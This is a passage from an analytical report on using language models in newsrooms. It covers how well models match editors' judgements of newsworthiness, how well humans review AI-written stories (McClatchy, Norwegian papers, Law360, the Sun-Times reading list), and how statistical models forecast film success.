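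Senior editors wrote a short guide to these values for their colleagues, who could fill in the gaps from experience. The version for LLMs was longer. On diversity, the editors' guide mentions under-reported communities, while the LLM guide specifies that Italian speakers in Switzerland count as a linguistic minority.

Editors and models both scored each story out of five, adding a point for each condition it met. This makes a score easy to explain, but the conditions can have odd effects. For diversity, a story gets one point for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, another for a disadvantaged age group or disability, and another for a gender or sexual minority. The last two points are for personal testimony and for explaining the group's vulnerability. Even an excellent report about Sami reindeer herders could therefore get no more than three points unless it also covered age, disability,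 gender or sexuality.

The researchers invited 30 editors to rate 30 randomly chosen articles, and 27 took part. Many skipped some of the articles, and one gave only a single rating. Some editors were also far stricter than others. One editor's average score for diversity was 0.18, while another's was 3.2.

Mel and Noir nevertheless report good agreement, with an intraclass correlation of 0.94 for in-depth analysis, 0.89 for cross-border relevance, 0.79 for diversity and 0.75 for a forward-looking approach. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the panel's average is. Individual editors agree much less, because averaging cancels out many of their differences. If 15 editors contributed to each average, 0.94 for the panel would correspond to about 0.52 for a single editor, and 0.75 to about 0.16. A model that matches the panel may therefore often disagree with the editor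 on duty.

Eight models rated the same articles: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Mistral NeMo, Command R+, Qwen 2.5 72B and WizardLM-2. Qwen and Mistral NeMo each picked four of the editors' top five articles. (The paper gives this as 75%, but four out of five is 80%.) Three models picked three, and the other three picked two. A random list would include two or more of the editors' top five about 18% of the time, so chance might explain the weakest results but almost certainly doesn't explain the strongest.

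The models also made some of the same mistakes. Six of the eight put the same article in their top five when the editors had not, and only one included the editors' fifth choice. A newsroom that used a second model to check the first could easily get the same wrong answer from both.

With only 30 articles, the test is too small to establish which model is best. Mistral NeMo beat the much larger Mistral Large, but replacing two or three articles might have reversed their order.

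### Using old home pages as a yardstick

Editors usually give important stories more space and put them nearer the top of the home page, so home pages provide a record of editorial judgement. This record is cheaper to collect than answers from panels of editors, who skip questions when they are busy. *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences* (Spangher, Vu and colleagues, 2025) introduced NewsHomepages, a dataset of 363,340 snapshots of more than 3,000 news sites, collected twice a day from 2019 to 2024.

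The researchers took pairs of stories from the same page and labelled one as preferred according to its size, its position or both. They then trained small language models to predict the preferred story from the text. The best was DistilBERT, trained on about 75,000 pairs from *The New York Times*. Three journalists also judged 100 pairs and agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of about 0.6). That is much higher than in Hagar and colleagues' test, perhaps because choosing the more important of two stories is easier than scoring each one.

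When size and position together defined the preferred story, the model's F1 score against the journalists' choices was 0.70. When size alone defined it, the model predicted the layout with an F1 of 0.93 but scored 0.31 against the journalists. It had learned to predict which stories were displayed larger, which was a poor guide to which ones journalists considered important.

The method also predicts layouts better for some outlets than others, with F1 scores of 0.81 for *The Daily Climate*, 0.39 for Fox News and 0.18 for the technology site Ars Technica. Scores may be lower where pages have an unusual design or list stories mainly by time.

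Even an accurate model of past layouts would repeat past editors' habits. Suppose a newspaper has put stories about rented housing near the bottom of the page for years because its editors own their homes. A model trained on those pages learns to rank such stories lower. If a new editor moves one to the top, a test based on past layouts counts that choice as an error. If the newspaper follows the model instead, the next set of training data contains the same habit.

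Some of the recorded choices may not be editors' own, because *The New York Times* was already using algorithms in parts of its home page during those years. A model trained on the layouts may therefore be learning partly what readers clicked on. Spangher, Vu and colleagues also warn that outlets could become more alike if they copied "successful" rankings.

A larger study with the same lead author shows how much of a model's success on such a test can come from topic alone. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which stories appeared in the upper half of the area at the top of a home page. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen promoted story above one that was not promoted, so chance is 0.5. Their first version scored 0.99, and removing clues such as the outlet's name and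 the order of the other headlines hardly changed that. The score fell to about 0.75 only when they balanced the topics, so that the model could no longer rely on disasters being near the top and lifestyle stories near the bottom. On the final cleaned text, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the stories scored 0.63, and a model that used only written criteria, with LLMs as judges, scored about 0.57.

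Balancing the topics makes this a harsh test because it removes choices such as putting a disaster above a lifestyle feature, which are a real part of news judgement. The lower scores measure the finer choices that remain. People who looked at the placements could still explain 69% to 90% of them using familiar news values such as timeliness, impact, proximity and conflict. The researchers conclude that the reasons can in principle be put into words. But explaining a decision is easier than predicting it, and the same news values could often have justified the opposite placement.

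In *What Is Newsworthy?*, Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of newsworthiness based on the audience's needs. In their model, an outlet wants to help its audience, but people give up something, such as time, to receive a report. The strength of the case for reporting an event is then given by a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading probability forecasts. Roughly, an event is more newsworthy the further it departs from what people expected. One such rule predicted many features of US television news. A newsroom could use such a rule to question its habits, but it would first need to estimate what its audience expects.

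### Agents that choose their own sources

Kraishan and colleagues tested a later stage of the work, in which an AI agent already has an assignment and must decide which sources to use. They compared four designs, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with the same search tools:

- a single agent that planned and did all the work
- a chain of five fixed stages, built with LangChain
- a team of three agents acting as researcher, writer and editor, built with CrewAI
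- an agent that kept revising its work until it judged the result good enough, built with AutoGPT

Each design did 50 tasks, which ranged from checking a fact to investigating conflicts of interest, making 200 runs in all.

The single agent consulted an average of 15 sources per task and cited 4.2, which gives the rejection rate of 71.7%. A "rejected" source is one the agent did not cite, though it may have learned something useful from the page before citing a better one. The agent dropped more than half of the sources before opening their full text, presumably judging them from search results. It cited 64% of the high-authority sources it consulted but only 18% of personal blogs. That preference is sensible for most stories but is a mistake when a blogger was the first to report the news. All four designs cited Wikipedia more than any other site.

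The team of agents was the most accurate, at 84.7%, followed by the chain at 76.9%, the single agent at 75.5% and the self-revising agent at 70.6%. These differences were not statistically significant (*p* = .066). If the designs were equally accurate, gaps at least this large would appear in about 6.6% of such experiments, and researchers usually require less than 5%. Each design did each task only once, so the experiment did not measure how much an agent's accuracy would vary if it repeated the same task.

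Kraishan and colleagues go further than their evidence when they recommend the team design for accuracy. The team may still be more accurate. The analysis treated the 200 runs as unrelated, and comparing the designs task by task might have shown a clearer difference. The evidence that the team is slower is stronger, since it took about 60 seconds per task while the others took 30 to 36.

Software produced the accuracy score by comparing each answer with one the researchers had prepared. The score therefore measures whether an agent found the expected facts, but gives little indication of whether it chose the most important ones. Warnings that an agent had been unable to find something appeared in at most 8% of any design's outputs, so an editor could easily mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one.

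### How much newer models may change

Most of the models in these studies are much less capable than those available in late 2026. Newer ones are probably better at finding leads, following long instructions and checking facts across many sources, so the accuracy figures for agents are likely out of date. An agent that can search a newsroom's archive could also spot duplicates and old news, which o3 could not do when it was given one article at a time.

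Agreement with editors may improve less, because editors disagree with each other and even a more capable model cannot match them all. Spangher, Huang and colleagues estimate that replacing their LLM judges with ideal ones would change the AUC of models that use written criteria by at most 0.031 on any of their tasks. This extrapolation assumes that the judges apply much the same criteria. A newer model might do better by proposing criteria that nobody had thought of.

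A new model can also do worse with an old prompt. GPT-5, the newest model Hagar and colleagues tested, produced 24 false leads, while o3 produced seven. They had not adapted the prompt to GPT-5, which might have done better if they had. Dungee (2026), in *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, finds that researchers have paid little attention to how newsrooms should evaluate AI tools, and she asks how to adjust those evaluations when models change. A newsroom could start by keeping a few hundred leads that its own editors have scored, including some they disagreed about, and testing each new model on them before switching to it.

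## Human review of AI-written and AI-checked stories: cases and experiments

Newsrooms that let AI write or rewrite copy usually require a person to approve it before publication. This review protects readers only if the reviewer catches errors, and few newsrooms seem to have measured how often reviewers do. The best evidence comes from editors' estimates, published mistakes, and experiments in other fields.

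### Three Norwegian newsrooms

For *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations what resources they spend on human review. He acknowledges that he is not a neutral observer, because he directs a media research centre that two of them help to fund and is preparing a grant application with the third.

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 articles a day, and an AI model proposes headlines, search terms and similar details for all of them. A second model checks these suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. The rejection rate is hard to interpret because some of the rejected suggestions may have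 been fine and some bad ones may have passed. The second model may also miss the same kinds of errors as the first, as most of the models in the European Broadcasting Union's test did.

The regional daily Bergens Tidende does not allow AI to write stories but uses it to write a short version of each finished one. The story's reporter checks the short version, and then an editor does. The newspaper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and two minutes, and the editor's another minute or two. Writing a short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.

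The newspaper's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. By these estimates, which are not based on timed work, AI saves them a total of 15 to 100 minutes a day. That assumes an editor would have read a human-written version anyway. If not, the editor's extra minute or two could cancel much of the saving.

Trattner thinks the check is quick because the checker already knows what the right answer looks like. In office work, he says, the checker often has to work that out first. He cites a survey of 1,150 US employees in which each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. Those documents were longer than a news summary, so who did the checking doesn't explain the whole gap. But his explanation is plausible, and if he is right, review will get slower or worse as the checker gets further from the original reporting.

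The development editor guesses that one in ten short versions needs fixing, usually because of clumsy grammar or a missing main point, and "almost never" because of invented facts. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. A colleague at Schibsted Media, which owns both newspapers, told Trattner that invented facts are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general. Both could be right, since condensing a finished story is easy and the reporter is well placed to spot errors.

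The third organisation, Fjell-Ljom, is a small local newspaper that has used AI for a wider range of tasks, including summarising documents, reworking press releases and drafting stories. Its editors, Vold and a colleague, describe the results in a Norwegian opinion piece, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test") (Vold, 2026). Over several hundred stories, the models invented quotes, mixed up dates and sums, and stated conclusions more confidently than the sources justified. When the editors asked for a summary of some meeting minutes that contained no quotations, the model several times returned invented ones whose content was roughly right.

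Reviewers can easily miss this kind of error if they check only whether the substance is true, because it is. *The New York Times*, a much larger newspaper, made a similar error in 2026, when it attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI tool's summary of his views, presented as a quotation. In its correction, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the newspaper blamed the reporter for not checking.

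Fjell-Ljom reduced the problem by adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer. A simpler program could do part of this job by searching the source for the exact words of each quotation, and the editors say they prefer fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules will work. They decided that a person must make the final decision on anything that needs journalistic judgement or where a mistake would do serious harm.

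### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

McClatchy, which owns 30 US newspapers, also asks reporters to check AI versions of their own stories. In early 2026 it introduced the Content Scaling Agent, a tool built on Anthropic's Claude. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, a journalist pastes in links to one or more published articles and picks up to five target audiences, and the tool writes new versions of 200 to 1,500 words. It can also produce bulleted summaries, video scripts and explainers designed to do well in Google searches.

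Executives told staff that the company needed more stories and that some of the new versions had done better than the originals. *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, in the newsletter What's New in Publishing, reports that the company's revenue fell by $34 million and that the tool wrote four of the company's top five articles in April.

McClatchy requires human review of everything its AI tool produces. In April 2026 *The Sacramento Bee* used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. According to Columbia Journalism Review, one sentence conflated the experiences of different women. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version but missed the mistake.

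The newspaper removed the line but published no correction, apparently against its own policy. Greg Farmer, an executive vice president at McClatchy, said the reporters had confirmed the article was factual, and an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even by his account, reviewers approved an unclear attribution in a story where attribution mattered a great deal.

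Trattner would expect the reporters to find checking easiest, but they still missed the problem. This may be because people who know a story well read an ambiguous sentence the way they know it should be read. Delay may also play a part. A reporter at Bergens Tidende checks a summary of a story they have just finished, but McClatchy often reworks older articles. In one example from TheWrap, the summary came out eight days after the original. *AI, meet CBA* (Phillips, 2026) quotes an account of a Tacoma feature that reappeared a few weeks later in a choppier version without its author's byline. After a few weeks, a reporter may need to go back to their notes to check a rewrite properly.

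Reporters' reluctance to put their names on AI-written stories may also affect human review. In March 2026, 31 of the 35 members of the Bee's union told managers that they would withhold their bylines from the tool's stories because they feared losing credibility with readers and sources, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Management agreed, and the Bee began publishing such stories under labels like "edited by" followed by an editor's name. Reporters still had to check the stories, but the person who appeared to vouch for them was an editor who might know much less about the subject. One union leader also worried that the extra work would overburden editors.

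Nobody has published how many AI-produced stories McClatchy has run or how many contained errors, so it is difficult to tell how common mistakes are. The Bee's AI-produced evening roundups have mixed up days of the week. A *Tri-City Herald* reporter told The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, that union members at the Herald had reviewed dozens of AI-generated lists on its website and found errors in many. One list confused a waterfront development called Point Ruston with the city of Ruston, and others credited the Herald with guides that local organisations had written to promote themselves. The union was in a dispute with the company and may have picked especially bad examples.

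A small factual error can still be costly. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in 2025, before the new tool arrived, AI use led the *Idaho Statesman* to wrongly announce that a local brewery was closing, and that the brewery's sales plunged.

McClatchy has since cut the staff available to check stories. In September 2026 it laid off more than 90 unionised staff. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. In November executives told employees that the local journalism the company had long relied on was no longer a viable business, according to Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*.

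In December McClatchy ordered reporters at five newspapers in Washington State and Idaho to use its AI tool at least once a week to summarise their earlier work. *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers* (Free Speech Center, 2026) reports that those who refuse face verbal warnings. The unions say that the tool makes errors and that the order breaks their contracts. *Idaho Statesman reporters say AI mandate is a breach of contract* (Luchetta, 2026) also covers their complaint.

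One summary a week is not much to check, and having the original reporter check it seems to work in Bergen. But a reporter who doesn't produce a summary gets a warning, while one who approves it after a quick glance probably gets no reaction unless someone notices a mistake.

### A reading list that nobody checked

The best-known failure of 2025 involved no review. In May, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books attributed to real authors, but only five of the books existed, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also printed the list.

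The list was part of a special section that the newspapers had bought from King Features, a content distributor owned by Hearst. The writer used AI for research and didn't check what it produced. A vice president of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, told a reporter that nobody there had reviewed the section either. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the vice president as saying that the company hadn't usually reviewed such inserts because they came from a newspaper publisher.

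In NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, the writer took all the blame and said the newspapers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate". But the newspapers share the responsibility, because looking up 15 titles in a library catalogue would have taken a few minutes and needed no knowledge of how the list was made. Every organisation involved could easily have done this check, but each relied on an earlier one to have done it.

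King Features fired the writer. The newspapers removed the section from their digital editions and began looking for other false material in it, according to AP's *Fictional fiction*. Those steps dealt with this list and its writer but would not prevent another faulty insert unless the newspapers also started reading the sections they buy.

### When software checks the journalist

At Law360, a legal news service owned by LexisNexis, AI checks stories written by people. Its "bias indicator" analyses reporters' drafts and suggests lines to edit so that they sound more impartial. Use was voluntary until 15 May 2025, when the editor-in-chief made AI tools mandatory for all stories. Other compulsory uses include drafting headlines and tagging stories (Roush, 2025, *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered “bias” tool*).

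The policy followed complaints by LexisNexis executives that some coverage leaned liberal, according to techyes' *Law360 is forcing reporters to use an AI ‘bias’ detector*, which summarizes Nieman Lab's reporting. That is a legitimate concern for an owner, particularly one whose customers are lawyers on both sides of most cases, but it is unclear whether the software can detect slant in a story.

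One documented output suggests that Law360's bias-detection tool sometimes can't distinguish a source's opinion from the reporter's. In a story about a Supreme Court ruling on workplace discrimination, the tool flagged a sentence in which experts described the decision's timing as "a key time in U.S. employment law". Beyond Search's *Lawyers Do What Lawyers Do* (2025) quotes the tool's explanation that the words "may suggest a perspective". They do, but the perspective is the experts', and reporting what experts think is a large part of legal journalism. A union campaign page, NYC CLC's *Tell Law360 That You Want To Read News Produced By Humans*, accuses the tool of frequently flagging quotations from sources and court filings as biased.

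These examples come from critics and may not be typical. A fair test would give the tool and a panel of editors the same drafts, without telling the editors what the tool had flagged, and count false alarms and missed slant. LexisNexis does not appear to have published such a test.

Law360 reporters could reject the AI bias detection tool's suggestions, and often did, but they still had to go through them. Over 90% of the union's members signed a petition asking to make use of the tool voluntary, according to beSpacific's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories*. In July 2025 the requirement was still in force and the union was negotiating over AI.

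A mandatory checker can influence copy even when reporters have the final say. Suppose a reporter knows that the tool will flag "landmark ruling" and that each flag takes a minute to dismiss. The easiest solution is to avoid the phrase, even when it is accurate. Records of accepted and rejected suggestions would not show this change, because the reporter would make it before the tool checked the draft.

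The *Los Angeles Times* went further and published its software's assessments. "Insights", launched in March 2025, labelled the political leaning of opinion pieces and added AI-generated summaries of opposing views. The technology site The Decoder reported that the newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, presented it as a remedy for information bubbles. According to the newspaper's own description, *L.A. Times Insights*, its editorial staff do not create the analysis.

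The day after the launch, the newspaper removed the feature from a column by Gustavo Arellano that mentioned the Ku Klux Klan. The AI text noted that local histories occasionally presented the 1920s Klan as a response to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Most outlets interpreted this as TheWrap did in *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*.

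Arellano pointed out that many reports had left out the last four words. With those words, the sentence can be read as criticising the histories for playing down the Klan, so it was probably more a badly written sentence in a very bad place than a defence of the Klan. A copy editor would have fixed it quickly, but a feature produced outside the newsroom was less likely to get a copy editor's attention. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* also discusses the omitted words, and its headline indicates that the newspaper has since moved on from the tool.

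### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The Bee's reporters may have shown it, but one case isn't enough to rule out haste or an ordinary slip. Researchers can tell these causes apart in experiments, where they know which suggestions are wrong. Most experiments have tested students, pilots or doctors, and very few seem to have tested working editors, so the error rates they found can't be applied directly to newsrooms.

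The task closest to journalism is fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true, some using search results and others using an explanation written by an LLM. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with the explanation worked faster, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. A newsroom that measured only average accuracy and speed would not notice that its checkers were doing badly on the stories that human review is meant to catch.

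Expertise helps, but it may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
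| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so managers could not have told them apart by looking at routine cases. The drop between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions also helped. Still, even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. An editor has some advantages over them, such as being able to phone a source, but usually has little time for each decision.

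In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 students in charge of a simulated flight. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that alerted them to events. When it failed to give an alert, these students responded correctly to 59% of events, while students who had no computer and watched the gauges themselves responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Newsroom tools that flag problems, such as Law360's detector or VG's second model, could have the same effect if editors start treating the absence of a flag as evidence that the copy is clean.

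### How many errors get through

The effect of a reviewer's catch rate is easy to underestimate. Suppose a newsroom publishes 200 AI-assisted stories a day and 2% of the drafts, or four a day, contain an error. These figures are assumptions, not estimates for VG or any other newspaper.

| | No review | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught per day | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
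| Errors published per day | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Errors published per year | 1,460 | 730 | 146 |

Both newsrooms with reviewers could truthfully tell readers that a person checks every story, but one publishes five times as many errors as the other. Even when reviewers catch 90% of errors, an error still gets into print about every two and a half days.

If each check takes two minutes, checking 200 stories takes six hours and 40 minutes a day, nearly a full-time job. That comes to 111 minutes for each error caught at the higher rate and 200 minutes at the lower one. The Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* argues that checking every output undercuts the speed and scale that make AI attractive. Bergens Tidende's estimates suggest that this isn't always true, because checking a story can take less time than writing one. But the objection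 becomes stronger as output grows. If a newsroom doubles the number of stories without adding reviewers, each check has to be twice as fast.

A second reviewer helps only if that person actually checks the story. Suppose a newsroom's drafts contain four errors a day and the reporter catches half of them. If the editor then catches half of the remaining two, the newsroom publishes one error a day. But if the editor relaxes because the reporter has already approved the story, and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the newsroom publishes 1.6 a day, not much better than with the reporter alone.

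Rare errors are also harder to find. If ten people share the 200 stories, each sees an error about every two and a half days. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading copy is a different task, but people probably become less careful at it too when they almost never find an error.

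If reviewers check less carefully as they come to trust the AI, that could cancel out some or all of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a newsroom produces 200 AI drafts a day, and a new model halves the share with errors from 2% to 1%. If reviewers who used to catch 90% of errors now catch only 70%, drafts with errors fall from four a day to two, but published errors rise from 0.4 a day to 0.6. Whether reviewers relax that much would have to be measured, and the answer may differ between a reporter checking their own story and an editor on a late shift with 40 summaries to approve.

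A newsroom could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by having an editor insert known errors into some drafts, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before publication. If reviewers caught 14 out of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Counting reviewers' corrections is not enough, because it leaves out the errors they miss. For the same reason, Bergens Tidende's estimate that one short version in ten needs a fix is not a full error rate.

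The inserted errors should resemble the ones that matter most. The table above counts a wrong weekday in an evening roundup the same as a statement attributed to the wrong witness in a sexual assault case. Reviewers might catch nearly all errors of the first kind but few of the second, which read like normal sentences. Fjell-Ljom's editors already decide where to require human checks based on how much harm a mistake would do, but Vold acknowledges that they have not yet built systematic tests they can rerun whenever the model, its instructions or the workflow changes.

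## Statistical forecasts of film success

A film's results aren't known until long after the greenlight, so researchers mostly test forecasting methods on past films. Several of these methods do better than guessing, but the most impressive figures come from tests that differ in important ways from a greenlight decision.

### How a forecast is built

A forecast needs inputs, an outcome and a rule that connects them. The inputs should be things a studio knows before it commits money, such as the script, genre, planned budget and perhaps the director and lead actors. The outcome can be revenue, profit, award nominations or viewing. Researchers use a program to find patterns linking inputs to outcomes in one group of films, the training set, and then use those patterns to predict the outcomes of other films, the test set.

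The fairest test is to train a model on older films and use it to predict the success of newer ones, because a studio deciding whether to make a film only has data on past releases. Many researchers instead split their films at random between training and testing. A model may then be trained on superhero films from 2009 and tested on one from 2003, so its prediction uses information about audiences' tastes that nobody had in 2003.

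The choice of outcome to predict also matters, because the film with the higher revenue may not be the more profitable one. *Batman v Superman* took $871 million worldwide and *Deadpool* took $763 million, so a revenue forecast would favour *Batman v Superman*. Celluloid Junkie's *AI Algorithm Predicts Box-office Success (Sort Of)* (2016) notes that *Deadpool* cost $58 million, while *Batman v Superman* officially cost $250 million and may have cost as much as $410 million.

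### Why films are hard to predict

*Predicting Movie Success with Multi-Task Learning* (Xie, 2025), citing 2002 work by the economists De Vany and Walls, reports that early statistical models based on facts such as genre, cast and budget explained only a limited part of the variation between films because revenue is so skewed. *Green-lighting Movie Scripts* (Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, 2010) cites a later paper by Walls and states that the huge variation in revenue fits the industry's view of greenlighting as a crapshoot. Some patterns do recur. De Vany and Walls found that R-rated films tended to give worse returns, and Eliashberg and colleagues found the same in 200 films from 1995 to 2006, of which 58% were rated R.

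An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *From Story Line to Box Office* (Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, 2007), shows how uneven the returns are. They assumed that a studio keeps 55% of US ticket sales and calculated its return on investment (ROI) as:

ROI = (0.55 × US box-office revenue − production budget) / production budget

Among 281 films from 2001 to 2004, returns on budget ranged from −97% to 677%. The median return was −27%, but a few big hits raised the average to about −7%. These figures leave out marketing costs, overseas sales and home viewing, so they are not the studios' true profits.

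Researchers usually predict the logarithm of revenue or ROI so that a few hits don't dominate the calculation, but this treats errors of the same proportion as equally bad. Forecasting $5 million for a film that takes $10 million counts the same as forecasting $150 million for one that takes $300 million, although the second error is 30 times larger in dollars.

### Forecasts from the story

Eliashberg and colleagues could find electronic scripts for only 52 of the 281 films in their 2007 study, so they used "spoilers", detailed plot summaries that viewers had posted online. Three people with film training answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether the hero was sympathetic and whether the ending was logical. Software added word counts and measures of style. The researchers then built 1,000 decision trees from 200 randomly chosen films and tested the trees' average predictions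 on the other 81.

| | Predicted below the median | Predicted above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Actually below | 34 | 6 |
| Actually above | 25 | 16 |

The program was right about 50 of the 81 films, or 61.7%. With so few films, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 51% to 72%. Most of the films it put in the higher group did well, but it also put 25 of the 41 better films in the lower group. A studio that rejected that whole group would have lost more than half of the better films.

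The financial result looks stronger. The 30 films with the highest forecasts would together have returned 5.1%, while 30 films chosen at random lost an average of 18.6%. As Knowledge at Wharton notes, 5.1% was hardly more than a US Treasury bond paid at the time. The large gap between the two portfolios also comes from a single random split of the films, and one hit can greatly change the return on a portfolio of 30.

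The spoilers are a more basic problem, because people wrote them after seeing the films and may describe films they enjoyed differently from films they didn't. Eliashberg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the spoilers are too matter-of-fact for it to matter much. They also found that the spoilers resembled the scripts on every measure for films where both were available. However, two of the three inputs the program used most were the share of passive sentences and the number of sentences, which partly reflect the fan's writing style.

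The 2010 study fixed this by using 200 real shooting scripts, and it added the production budget, which was a strong predictor by itself. Using budget alone, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 2.03. Adding everything the researchers had extracted from the scripts reduced that only slightly, to about 1.98. Both factors are converted from the paper's average errors, which are in logarithms. When the researchers applied their 2007 method to the same films, it did slightly worse than the budget alone.

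The three readers did not always agree on what the scripts contained. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), was 0.79 on whether a story had a strong villain but 0.01 on whether its premise was important to audiences, a question that probably matters more to executives. *Assessing Box Office Performance Using Movie Scripts* (2014) continues this work, again using only the script and the estimated budget.

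### Forecasts of profit from cast and plot

Lash and Zhao (2015), in *Early Predictions of Movie Success*, used a larger sample and tried to predict profit while a film was still in planning. They collected 2,506 films released from 2000 to 2010, leaving out sequels, remakes and franchise films. Only 36% took more at the box office than they cost to make. Revenue and ROI were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

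One study predicted film success from inputs including the genre, topics in the plot synopsis, the season of release, the past profits of the director and actors, and the actors' experience in that genre. A film counted as a success if its ROI was in the top 30%. The best program was right 83% of the time, but a program that predicted failure for every film would have been right 70% of the time. Two older methods tested for comparison were right 70% and 72% of the time.

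The paper's other results show what 83% would mean in practice. Of 1,000 similar films, 300 would succeed. The program would approve about 210 films, of which about 172 would succeed, and it would reject the other 128 successes. That might suit an investor who can afford only a few films, but it might not suit a studio that needs every hit it can get.

Lash and Zhao's definition of success is also generous, because it counts all ticket sales as income. A film that cost $100 million and took $124 million would barely qualify. If the studio kept only 55% of those sales, it would have lost $32 million before paying for any marketing.

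The test also mixed earlier and later films. Lash and Zhao divided the films into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine, so films from 2010 could influence a prediction for 2001. They define an actor's total gross as the revenue from all of that actor's films, without stating that they left out later ones. If they included those, some inputs contained information about the future. The 83% is therefore probably higher than the model would achieve in real investment decisions, though it's hard to guess by how much.

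The input most strongly associated with a high return on investment was the average profit of earlier films that the same director and actors had made together. This is useful to investors, but it favors established names over newcomers.

### Forecasts of award nominations

In *Screenplay Quality Assessment*, Chiu, Feng and colleagues (2020) tried to predict whether a script had received a writing nomination from the Writers Guild, the Academy Awards, the Golden Globes or BAFTA. They chose nominations as a measure closer to artistic merit than box-office results, which also depend on marketing and competition. They used two collections of scripts, one of 897 with 24% nominated and one of 868 with 13% nominated.

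Their program counted words in short passages around nine points where screenwriting manuals place major turns in the story. It also measured how the two main characters' speech and emotions changed between those points, and how varied their vocabulary was. The researchers scored the program by averaging its F1 for nominated scripts and its F1 for the rest. The best versions scored 62 out of 100 on the first collection and 65 on the second.

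BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 43 and 46 on the two collections. A program that predicted no nominations would score about the same, so BERT had learned almost nothing useful about the scripts. Chiu and colleagues' simpler method clearly did better, but each test set had only about 90 scripts, with perhaps 20 nominated in one collection and 11 in the other. Chiu and colleagues also tried several combinations of measures, and the best combination differed between the collections. The scores would probably be lower on new scripts.

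*Predicting Oscar-Nominated Screenplays with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) addresses the same problem using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. It does so because Chiu and colleagues' method needed so many hand-built measures. Better text representations may well improve the predictions, but award voters judge scripts that have already been made into films, often with good actors speaking the lines. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that a script without a nomination is not necessarily worse, and that they could not easily collect unproduced scripts with expert reviews.

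### Comcast's test of language models

LLMs might suit this work because they can process a synopsis and are trained on a great deal of text about films. *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (Agah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the US media company Comcast, in which three versions of Meta's Llama model ranked newly released films by how popular they would become on Comcast's platform. The films came out six to 12 months after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned from that data which ones had done well.

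The baseline was BERT, which converted each film's description into numbers and ranked the films by their similarity to the 100 titles that had been most popular in the weeks before release. The table shows how the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, compared with BERT depending on the information Llama was given.

| Information given to the largest model | How often it picked the top film, relative to the baseline | How many of the top three it found, relative to the baseline |
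|---|---|---|
| Genre | −80% | −17% |
| Synopsis | −25% | +19% |
| Genre, synopsis, content rating, character types, mood and era | −17% | +8% |
| All of these, plus cast, crew and awards | +28% | +31% |

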